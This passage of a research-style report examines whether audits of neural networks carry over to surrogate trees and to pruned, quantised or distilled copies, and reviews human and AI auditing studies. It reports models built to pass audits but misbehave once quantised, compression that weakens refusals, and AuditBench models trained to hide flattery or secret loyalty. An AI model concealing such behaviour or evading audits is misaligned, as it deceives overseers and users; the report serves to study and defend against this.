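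Farooq and Iqbal ran the original networks in simulation to check whether the results also apply to them. The measured rates were within 0.6 percentage points of the calculated ones. For seven drones, the calculated collision probability was 0.41 percent and the simulated one was 0.38 percent. This is reassuring, but an auditor could have collected the same sampling evidence without building any trees. At a disagreement rate of 2.1 percent, a tree and its network would choose different actions about four times per drone in a 200-step run, and the proof does not cover what happens after those disagreements.

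### Which model the proof covers

Engineers have three main options once they have a tree:

| Option | What a proof about the tree covers | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the tree instead of the network | The system in use | The tree may perform worse |
| Convert the network exactly and keep using it | The network | The tree can be too large to build |
| Keep the network and use an approximate tree to explain it | Only the tree | The network may behave differently |

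Bastani and colleagues intended the tree to replace the network, as did Frosst and Hinton. This makes sense when a small tree performs the task well enough, as in toy Pong. The tree then needs its own tests, because copying can introduce faults that the network did not have.

With the third option, an auditor could try to prove that the network and the tree choose the same action in every relevant state. But that proof would have to cover the network itself, so it would involve all the difficulties the tree was supposed to avoid.

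If the network contains a hidden rule, it matters whether the tree replaces the network or only describes it. Suppose the brake controller contains the extra unit that releases the brake at closing speeds above 40, and engineers train a tree to copy it using only states with lower speeds. The rule never affects the training labels, so the tree would probably still brake at a speed of 41. Putting the tree in control of the car would then remove a dangerous fault. But if the network stays in control, the car would still fail to stop at speeds above 40, even if engineers had correctly proved that the tree always brakes.

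## Does an audit of one version hold for the compressed version?

People often use a different model from the one evaluators examined. For example, chat models on phones and laptops are usually 4-bit copies, as Kaya notes in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?* (2026). Engineers make these copies by quantisation, which stores each weight with fewer bits. A 4-bit weight can take only 16 values, and the copy is about a quarter of the original's size.

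To save work, an auditor might examine only the original network or only the compressed version, then apply the findings to the other. This assumes that the two behave alike wherever it matters. As with a decision tree copied from a network, a proof about one version covers the other only if their outputs always match.

Even a small rounding error can mean that a proof about the original network no longer holds for the compressed one. In the brake controller, suppose quantisation changes only the weight that multiplies A, from 0.1 to 0.09. At a closing speed of 10 and a gap of 14, the brake value drops from 0.6 to 0.54, which a tester might accept. But at a speed of 40 and a gap of 20, A outputs 60 and B outputs 50, so the brake value is 5.4 − 5 = 0.4 instead of 1. The proof that the original brakes fully in such cases is still correct, but it doesn't apply to the quantised version.

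### How an average hides lost cases

Engineers usually check a compressed network by measuring its overall accuracy. Suppose they test a pedestrian detector on 10,000 images, 100 of which show people in wheelchairs.

| | Original | Compressed |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images judged correctly (of 9,900) | 9,603 | 9,643 |
| Wheelchair images judged correctly (of 100) | 80 | 40 |
| Overall accuracy | 96.83% | 96.83% |

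A compressed network can have the same accuracy as the original but miss three times as many people in wheelchairs. If compression makes b correct answers wrong and f wrong answers correct, accuracy on N images changes by only (f − b)/N, even though b + f answers have changed. *Weight Pruning Amplifies Bias* (2026) cites a study of language models in which quantisation flipped 5 to 13.6 percent of answers between correct and incorrect, while accuracy fell by less than 2 percent.

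Hooker, Courville and colleagues (2019), in *What Do Compressed Deep Neural Networks Forget?*, looked for such hidden changes in image classifiers. For each level of pruning, they trained 30 networks on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They counted the classes whose accuracy changed significantly more or less than average. They also counted how many of about 50,000 test images had a different most common answer among the 30 compressed networks than among 30 uncompressed ones.

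| Version | Accuracy | Classes affected unevenly | Images with a changed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 76.68% | – | – |
| 50% of weights deleted | 75.87% | 170 | 2,193 |
| 70% deleted | 75.02% | 372 | 3,073 |
| 90% deleted | 72.60% | 637 | 5,136 |
| 16-bit weights | 76.65% | 58 | 2,019 |
| 8-bit weights and arithmetic | 76.46% | 119 | 2,093 |

Hooker and colleagues call this selective forgetting, because the losses in the worst-affected classes were much larger than the gains elsewhere. The row for 16-bit weights gives a baseline. The statistical test flagged 58 of the 1,000 classes, close to the 50 or so it would flag by chance. Rounding to 16 bits barely changed the accuracy but still changed the answer for 2,019 images, so many of the images affected by light pruning are probably borderline cases whose answers any small disturbance could change. Deleting 70 or 90 percent of the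 weights had effects well above this baseline.

The uncompressed network classified only about 40 percent of the affected images correctly, compared with 77 percent of all test images. Hooker and colleagues asked 85 people to describe a sample of 1,230 images. About 44 percent of the affected images required a choice between closely related classes, such as two kinds of crab, compared with 9 percent of the others. Of the affected images, 20 percent had a wrong or inadequate label, compared with 9 percent of the others, so not every changed answer is a new mistake.

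Moderate pruning can help with difficult examples. In *Pruning's Effect on Generalization Through the Lens of Training and Regularization*, Jin, Carbin and colleagues (2022) pruned image classifiers to the level that gave the best accuracy. These networks fitted their training examples better than unpruned ones, especially the examples with the most influence on learning. An unpruned network given the same extra training that pruning involves did about as well as networks pruned to a wide range of levels, so part of the benefit came from the extra training.

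### Can a small copy stand in for the original?

Stanton, Izmailov and colleagues (2021), in *Does Knowledge Distillation Really Work?*, tested how closely a distilled network (the student) matches the network it imitates (the teacher). They often gave the student and teacher the same design, so a perfect copy was possible. With a small network for handwritten digits, the student and teacher gave the same answer for more than 99 percent of test images. With a larger network for photographs in 100 classes, the two agreed on about 77 percent. The highest agreement for such photographs was 86 percent, when one student imitated the combined output of five networks.

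The students had enough capacity to match the teacher, but training did not find the weights that would do so. Students agreed with the teacher on 79 percent of the images used for distillation after 300 passes through the data, and on only 83 percent after 5,000. Stanton and colleagues then started some students from a mixture of the teacher's final weights and random ones. After training, the student matched the teacher almost perfectly when the teacher's weights made up 37.5 percent of the mixture, but not when they made up 25 percent.

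You can't tell from a student's accuracy how closely it copies its teacher. Some students were more accurate than their teachers, so they can't have been exact copies. Students also often agreed with a teacher they hadn't learned from nearly as much as that teacher's own students did. Much of the agreement therefore comes from all the networks answering easy cases correctly. An auditor would want the student to have its teacher's particular faults, and high agreement is weak evidence that it does.

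Later studies support this caution. *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found less than 100 percent agreement between student and teacher in every test. *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation* (2025) found that a student language model's performance was only weakly related to its agreement with its teacher.

A student that gives the same answers as its teacher may still calculate them differently. Haskins and Adams (2025), in *Distilled Circuits*, compared GPT-2 with DistilGPT2, a distilled version with half as many layers, on continuing a sequence of numbers. One attention head in GPT-2 kept track of earlier numbers. DistilGPT2 had no equivalent head and relied more heavily on fewer parts, so an auditor who used its circuit to explain GPT-2 would get it wrong. *Circuit Distillation* (2025) proposes training students to match the teacher's circuits as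 well as its outputs, but this requires first finding those circuits in the teacher, which is the work the auditor hoped to avoid.

Researchers also simplify a model's internal values to make them easier to study. Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues trained small transformers to match opening and closing brackets (*Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models*, 2023). They reduced the values that control attention in one layer to as few as four dimensions. On familiar arrangements of brackets, the simplified model made nearly the same predictions as the original. On new arrangements, the original was still almost perfect, but the simplified model often gave different answers.

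In another simplification, Friedman and colleagues forced the layer to attend to only one earlier bracket at a time. The simplified model matched the original on new arrangements of brackets but was slightly more accurate on more deeply nested ones. An auditor who studied the simplified model would have overestimated how well the original handles deep nesting.

They found a similar problem in models trained on Java code. They simplified an attention head that seems to help the model copy earlier words. Among repeated words that the original model predicted correctly, the simplified model made the same prediction 75 percent of the time in Java but as little as 61 percent in other languages. Simplified models can therefore pass the prediction test on familiar data but fail it in the new situations that most concern an auditor.

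### Safety after compression

An audit of the original might still be useful if safety declined in step with ability, because ordinary performance tests would then reveal the loss of safety. Von Rad, Cao and Geiger (2026) tested whether this happens in two language models in *UniComp*. The table gives each compressed version's scores as a percentage of the original's. SparseGPT is a pruning method like Wanda, while AWQ and GPTQ use sample text to decide how to round the weights.

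| Method | Llama 3.1 8B: reasoning | Llama 3.1 8B: safety | Qwen 2.5 7B: reasoning | Qwen 2.5 7B: safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wanda, half the weights deleted | 40 | 101 | 79 | 77 |
| SparseGPT, half the weights deleted | 48 | 101 | 76 | 78 |
| AWQ, 4-bit | 87 | 98 | 95 | 93 |
| GPTQ, 4-bit | 81 | 84 | 99 | 87 |
| SmoothQuant, 8-bit | 88 | 102 | 97 | 96 |
| Distillation (a different method for each model) | 61 | 84 | 57 | 72 |

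Across all 17 combinations of model and method, retained performance and retained safety were almost unrelated (rank correlation −0.04). Pruning ruined Llama's reasoning but left its safety score intact, while in Qwen it reduced both by about a fifth. Opposing changes may also cancel out and leave a safety score near 100, because the score combines resistance to harmful requests with willingness to answer harmless ones.

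Kadadekar (2026), in *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization*, found larger failures. In nine of 45 quantised versions of six models, a measure of answer quality changed by no more than 2 points, but refusals of harmful requests fell by 12 to 68 points. The worst was a GPTQ version of Llama 3.2 1B. Seven of the nine were among the 11 versions made with AWQ or GPTQ. Refusal rates changed by less than 3 points in versions that used the popular GGUF format with about 5 or more bits per weight.

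Knowing which compression method was used is not enough to predict how a model's safety will change. Kadadekar's AWQ version of Llama 3.2 3B refused harmful requests 23 percentage points less often than the original. Kaya also made an AWQ version of this model and found no significant change in how often it complied with jailbreaks, prompts written to get around a model's safety training. The two experiments used different software and prompts, and it is unclear which of these explains the difference.

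Kaya also tested whether any rounding error of a given size would have the same effect. A standard 4-bit method reduced Llama 3.2 3B's compliance with jailbreaks from 45.0 to 34.8 percent. The model also refused 5.7 percentage points more of the harmless requests written in the same style, so it had not become better at recognising harm. Qwen 2.5 3B changed in the opposite direction. When Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply, the 4-bit version produced harmful content 24.2 percent of the time, compared with 18.0 percent for the original. An AI model judged these replies, and Kaya's own labels gave a larger increase of 19.4 percentage points, with a wide margin of error.

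Kaya then shuffled the rounding errors or replaced them with random ones of the same size. The altered errors had almost no effect on average, so the specific pattern of errors matters. When Kaya added only half of the real error to Llama's weights, its score on a common measure of text prediction barely changed, but its compliance with jailbreaks fell by 5.8 points. None of the 8-bit versions showed a clear overall shift, although 3 to 10 percent of individual replies got a different label in the test that supplied the start of the reply.

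*Mechanistically Interpreting Compression in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that, in models that process images and text, pruning caused refusals to break down sharply between 30 and 50 percent sparsity, while 4-bit quantisation preserved refusals better.

Distillation can weaken refusals even when the training data are harmless. In *Understanding the Role of Prompt Template in Knowledge Distillation for Safety Alignment*, Budathoki, Dhakal and colleagues (2026) distilled larger models into smaller ones that already had safety training. On one set of harmful requests, a Llama student complied with 12 percent before distillation. Afterward it complied with 40 percent if the training text included the usual markers for user and assistant turns, and 30 percent if it didn't. These figures don't compare the student with its teacher. Ordinary training on the same data, with the markers,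 raised compliance to 22.5 percent, so some of the increase probably comes from further training in general.

Other distilled models became safer in some ways and worse in others. In *Does Reasoning Preserve Alignment?* (2026), models distilled from a reasoning model refused 32 percent of harmless moral questions, while ordinary models refused 0.5 percent. However, the distilled models leaked less private information. *Safety Evaluation and Enhancement of DeepSeek Models in Chinese Contexts* (2025) compared six models before and after distillation. Refusals of risky questions declined, and harmful replies became rarer in most models but more common in two.

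### Harmful behaviour in a small set of weights

One reason safety can change while general ability does not may be that it depends on relatively few weights. Arditi and colleagues found in 2024 that refusal in several chat models depends on a single direction, a particular pattern in the model's internal values. Orgad, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism*, looked for the weights behind harmful replies. They used three steps:

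1. Collect harmful replies from a version of the model whose safeguards they had disabled.
2. Score each weight by multiplying it by the gradient, the rate at which the model's loss on these replies changes as the weight increases. A weight of 0.2 with a gradient of −0.05 scores −0.01, so deleting it should make the harmful replies slightly less likely.
3. Delete the weights with the most negative scores, except those that matter for harmless tasks.

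Orgad and colleagues found that deleting 0.0005 to 0.001 percent of a model's weights, or about 40,000 to 80,000 weights in a model with 8 billion parameters, greatly reduced harmful replies, even under strong jailbreaks. Deleting random weights of similar magnitude did not have this effect. Most general abilities survived, though the models followed instructions less well and refused more harmless requests. The weights they identified using requests for malware also mattered for hate speech and other kinds of harm.

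The effect of compression on safety can therefore depend more on which weights are deleted than on how many. *Pruning Unsafe Tickets* (2026) reports that targeted pruning cut unsafe outputs from 24.2 to 4.3 percent in one model and from 15.8 to 3.8 percent in another. Auditors could use the location of weights linked to unsafe outputs to choose which parts of a compressed model to examine first, or to test whether a safety problem depends on those weights.

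However, these weights do not fully explain harmful behaviour. The model stops working if only they remain, and deleting them does not remove its knowledge of harmful subjects. Further training on harmful examples largely restored the behaviour. The method also requires examples of the behaviour, and Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim point out that such searches do not reveal everything a model contains.

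Refusal may also be less concentrated than harmful generation. In the study of vision-language models, removing 30 supposedly safety-critical components from a pruned model had no more effect on refusals than removing random ones. In Kadadekar's tests, the refusal direction was almost unchanged in every quantised model, including those that had stopped refusing many harmful requests, so measuring it did not identify the dangerous versions.

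### Testing the version that people use

Auditors can avoid assuming that the original's test results still apply by testing the compressed version itself. They can also compare it with the original. Hooker and colleagues' method doesn't require knowing the correct answers, so an auditor could run both versions on large numbers of real inputs and examine the cases where they disagree. For language models, comparing an 8-bit version with the original can show how many replies change even when the overall refusal rate does not. However, every new build needs its own tests, and third parties often make these builds.

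Retesting the compressed version can still miss rare failures. If compression creates a fault that affects one request in 10,000, a test with 1,000 random requests has about a 90 percent chance of missing it. Comparing the two versions doesn't help if the test lacks the inputs that trigger the fault. A fault that both versions share would not appear as a disagreement.

Auditors would also have to recheck any explanation of the original model and prove each verified property again for the new weights. Some tools may carry over. Gupte and colleagues found that pruning an existing sparse autoencoder worked about as well as training a new one for the pruned model. But even if a tool can be reused, the circuits it helped find may no longer work the same way.

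Finally, someone could design a model to pass the audit and misbehave only after compression. Egashira and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024 with models that seemed harmless at full precision but behaved harmfully once quantised. Testing the quantised version could reveal such an attack, but only if the tests covered the behaviour the attacker had hidden.

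## Do people catch more faults when the model is smaller?

People have usually found smaller models' answers easier to predict, but there is much less evidence that they find smaller models' faults easier to notice. Most interpretability research measures something easier than noticing faults, such as whether crowd workers can name objects from the heat maps of pruned image classifiers. A few experiments have tested whether people can predict a simple model's answers, correct its mistakes or find a gap in its rules.

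### A price model with two features or eight

Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018), in *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, ran four experiments with 3,800 people in total. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with the help of a model that used either two features or eight. Some saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The two-feature formula was:

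price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

This model has three parameters, and the eight-feature model has nine, as many as the brake controller. The two models' rounded predictions were the same for nearly every apartment in the study, so any differences in participants' behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

In the first experiment, participants guessed what the model would predict for each new apartment. Those who saw the two-feature formula guessed most accurately, while those who saw the eight-feature formula did worse than people who saw no formula at all.

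The researchers then tested whether people would correct the models' mistakes. Both models ignore the balance between bathrooms and bedrooms, so they overprice small apartments with many bathrooms. For a real apartment with one bedroom, two bathrooms and 750 square feet, the two-feature formula gives $1.19 million, but the apartment sold for $649,000. People without a model estimated this price better than people with one. For an invented apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, both models predicted about $1.5 million. The table shows how seeing the formula affected people's corrections to that price.

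| Experiment | People | What the researchers changed | Effect of seeing the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | – | People corrected the price less |
| 2 | 750 | Prices were a tenth as high | People corrected the price less |
| 3 | 1,000 | People made their own estimates before seeing the model | No detectable effect |
| 4 | 800 | Half the people saw a warning that the apartment was unusual | People corrected the price less without the warning, with no detectable effect when they saw it |

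The formula seems to have distracted people from the apartment itself. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues saw no strong effect of the number of features on these corrections, although their tests detected some difference in the second and third experiments.

These participants were members of the public pricing apartments, and nobody had asked them to look for faults in the model. The researchers were looking for faults, and the formula helped them choose the unusual apartments. They could see that a model adding $350,000 for every bathroom would misprice those apartments, and they note that seeing this would have been harder with a hidden model. Auditors also look for faults, so the experiments are better evidence about people who rely on a small model's advice than about people who audit it.

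### Trees, rule lists and tiny networks

Several studies have varied the size of a model and measured how well people can follow it. *An Evaluation of the Human-Interpretability of Explanation* (Lage, Chen and colleagues, 2019) tested people on sets of 2, 5 or 10 rules for recommending meals or medicines to imaginary aliens, so that nobody could rely on prior knowledge. Each extra rule added about one second to the time people took to answer a question. In a separate experiment, each new concept in the rules added about six seconds. Neither change had a detectable effect on accuracy.

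People also took 8 to 13 seconds longer when the rules defined a concept separately and then referred to it by name than when the rules repeated the full condition wherever it applied. Naming the parts of a model may therefore not make it quicker to follow.

The kind of question affected accuracy more than the number of lines did. People found it harder to tell whether changing one input would change the result than to work out the result itself. *With Friends Like These, Who Needs Explanations?* (2025) reports the same pattern for a system that recommends items to groups, where questions about changing an input also took about twice as long. This matters for audits because an auditor usually wants to know what would happen in a different situation.

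Ten rules are far fewer than the 384 tests in VIPER's tree for Atari Pong. Lage and colleagues also excluded people who failed the practice questions, which probably raised accuracy at every size.

In *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019) found that people took longer and made more mistakes as models got larger. They asked 1,000 people to work through a decision tree, a logistic regression (a weighted sum turned into a probability) or a small neural network, and then to say how a slightly different input would change the answer. They measured size by the number of operations needed for one answer. In one tree, an answer five levels down took 17 operations and an answer ten levels down took 32.

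People could no longer do the task with the largest networks, although these had at most five inputs and three ReLUs per layer. Participants worked one step at a time on a form that told them what to multiply and add. Networks far smaller than the 19-neuron driving controller can therefore fail Lipton's standard of simulatability, at least for readers without training.

People's preferences are also a poor guide to what helps them. In *Natural Language Specification of Reinforcement Learning Policies through Differentiable Decision Trees* (2021), 231 people predicted an agent's actions from a decision tree, a program or a written description. Those with the tree got at least one more question right, on average, than those with a written description. Yet people rated an improved version of the description as more useful than the tree.

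### Short rules for a robot

An auditor who can follow each rule still has to work out everything that the rules allow. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested this with 62 people and a game of capture the flag on a grid. The title stands for signal temporal logic, a formal language for rules about time, such as "at some point in the first 20 steps, the robot is at the flag". Each participant judged 30 sets of rules and chose one of three answers:

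- every path that the rules allow wins the game
- some path that the rules allow loses the game
- no path can satisfy the rules.

For example, rules that require the robot to reach the flag within 20 steps and be home within 30 do not mention its opponents. The robot could obey these rules and still lose by walking into an opponent.

On average, people were right 45 percent of the time. Half of the rule sets were valid, meaning that every allowed path wins, so someone who judged every set valid would have scored about 50 percent. People tended to judge rules valid, so they were usually right about valid rules and usually wrong about rules that allowed the robot to lose, which are the ones an audit most needs to catch.

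The rules were short, with 17 to 49 symbols. Errors rose slightly with length and nesting, but shorter rules were not detectably easier. Siu and colleagues showed the rules as formulas, indented English text or decision trees. People preferred the text, but the format made no detectable difference to their accuracy.

Expertise helped only a little. The correlation between familiarity with formal methods and a person's score was 0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation. The 13 people who knew the field well were very confident, and equally so whether they were right or wrong.

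In a follow-up study, also titled *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tested whether working through examples would help. They asked 55 people whether rules would always lead to a win, this time with only two possible answers. Some participants first had to draw paths that obeyed the rules, and a program checked the paths for some of these participants. Those who drew paths took about twice as long but were not detectably more accurate, scoring 66 to 67 percent compared with 62 percent for the others. These figures exclude eight people who gave up, and guessing would give 50 percent.

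One participant imagined that the robot was "suicidal" and looked for ways it could lose while obeying the rules, much as a verifier searches for a counterexample. A computer could have solved these games, because the condition for winning was precise. Hurley and colleagues used that condition as a stand-in for goals that are hard to write down, such as completing a task safely, where a person has to decide whether the rules are good enough.

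These results weaken the case that people can check small trees and short formal descriptions by reading them. They also point to a weakness in formal verification, since even experts may not notice what a specification leaves out. Siu and colleagues examined 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that described such formal rules as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people.

### A sparse final layer

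The best evidence that sparsity helps people find faults comes from *Leveraging Sparse Linear Layers for Debuggable Deep Networks* (Wong, Santurkar and Mądry, 2021). The paper replaced only a network's final layer, which adds up weighted features to score each possible answer, with a sparse one. In the image classifier ResNet-50, the usual final layer uses 2,048 features for each of 1,000 classes. The sparse version used about 20 to 30 per class, and accuracy fell from 74.0 to 72.2 percent.

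To test whether people could predict the model's output, the researchers showed crowd workers pictures of five features that the final layer used for one class, along with their weights, but did not name the class. The workers then chose which of three images the model would rate most likely to belong to that class. They were right 63 percent of the time with the sparse layer and 36 percent with the dense one. Random guessing would give 33 percent. A person has time to look at only a few features, and five are a large share of what the sparse layer uses but a tiny share of the dense layer's 2,048.

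Wong and colleagues also found a real fault this way. Earlier researchers had trained a language model to detect toxic comments without treating words for religions, nationalities and other identities as signs of toxicity. When Wong and colleagues gave the model a sparse final layer, its features showed that it now treated these words as signs that a comment was harmless. After they added "christianity" to the end of toxic comments that the sparse version had caught, it classified 74 percent of them as harmless. The version with the original dense layer did the same for 62 percent of the altered comments, but its features had not made the problem obvious.

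This suggests that auditors can use a simplified model without assuming that it matches the original. They can read the sparse version for possible faults, then test for each one in the model that people will use.

The evidence from crowd workers looking for faults is more mixed. Workers examined images that strongly activated a feature and described what the images had in common. They could do this in 20 percent more cases for the sparse layer, but they judged a smaller share of those patterns to be spurious, meaning part of the surroundings instead of the object. It is therefore unclear whether they found more spurious patterns overall.

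In another test, the researchers examined images the sparse model had misclassified. Switching off a single feature corrected more than 30 percent of these errors. Workers shown a picture of that feature said it matched the image 71 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for a random feature. People could therefore often see what had misled the model. The test did not include a dense layer, so it does not measure how much sparsity helped.

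A sparse final layer is also only a small part of the network, and the layers that calculate the features stay as they were.

### AI systems as auditors

The time saved by shrinking a network matters less for an AI auditor, which does not need five seconds for each multiplication, but clearer parts could still help it. Language models explained sparse networks better than dense ones in experiments by Korznikov and colleagues and by Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim, but neither group asked the language models to find a fault.

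Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) tested fault finding in *AuditBench*. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, a language model with 70 billion parameters, each to have one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or being secretly loyal to a country, and not to admit it. An agent based on another language model, Claude Haiku 4.5, then investigated each version and made ten guesses about its behaviour. The audit counted as a success if any guess was right.

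With ordinary conversation alone, the agent succeeded in 35.5 percent of audits. The best tool raised this to 58.0 percent. This tool used another AI model to write many different text openings, which the audited model then continued outside the usual chat format. Tools that examined the model's internals helped less, and sparse autoencoders made little difference on any group of models.

The agent's success depended heavily on how the researchers had planted the behaviour. Some models had learned it from documents describing it, and others from example conversations. With the best tool, the agent succeeded in more than 80 percent of audits of the models trained on documents, but the tool helped only modestly with the others. All of these models were the same size, so size cannot explain the gap.

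Some tools revealed useful evidence that the agent failed to use. It called the tools too rarely, could not separate the evidence from noise, or did not turn it into a correct guess. People who saw the apartment price formula similarly failed to use information in front of them that could have exposed the mistake.

Other recent work on AI auditors does not settle how the audited model's size affects auditing. *Automated Interpretability and Feature Discovery in Language Models with Agents* (2026) presents an agent that proposes an explanation of a feature, designs tests of that explanation and revises it. The paper suggests, but does not show, that such agents will benefit from weight-sparse models as these grow. *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) uses small neural networks as auditors for tasks such as detecting lies in a language model's replies. The study varies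 the auditor's size, the number of queries it can make and how many of the model's layers it can access.

Sheshadri and colleagues also released versions of their models based on Qwen 3 14B, which has a fifth as many parameters as the Llama model. But Qwen and Llama also differ in design and original training, so comparing them would not isolate the effect of size. A better experiment would plant the same behaviours in a dense model and a weight-sparse model of equal ability, and give the same agent the same amount of time with each.
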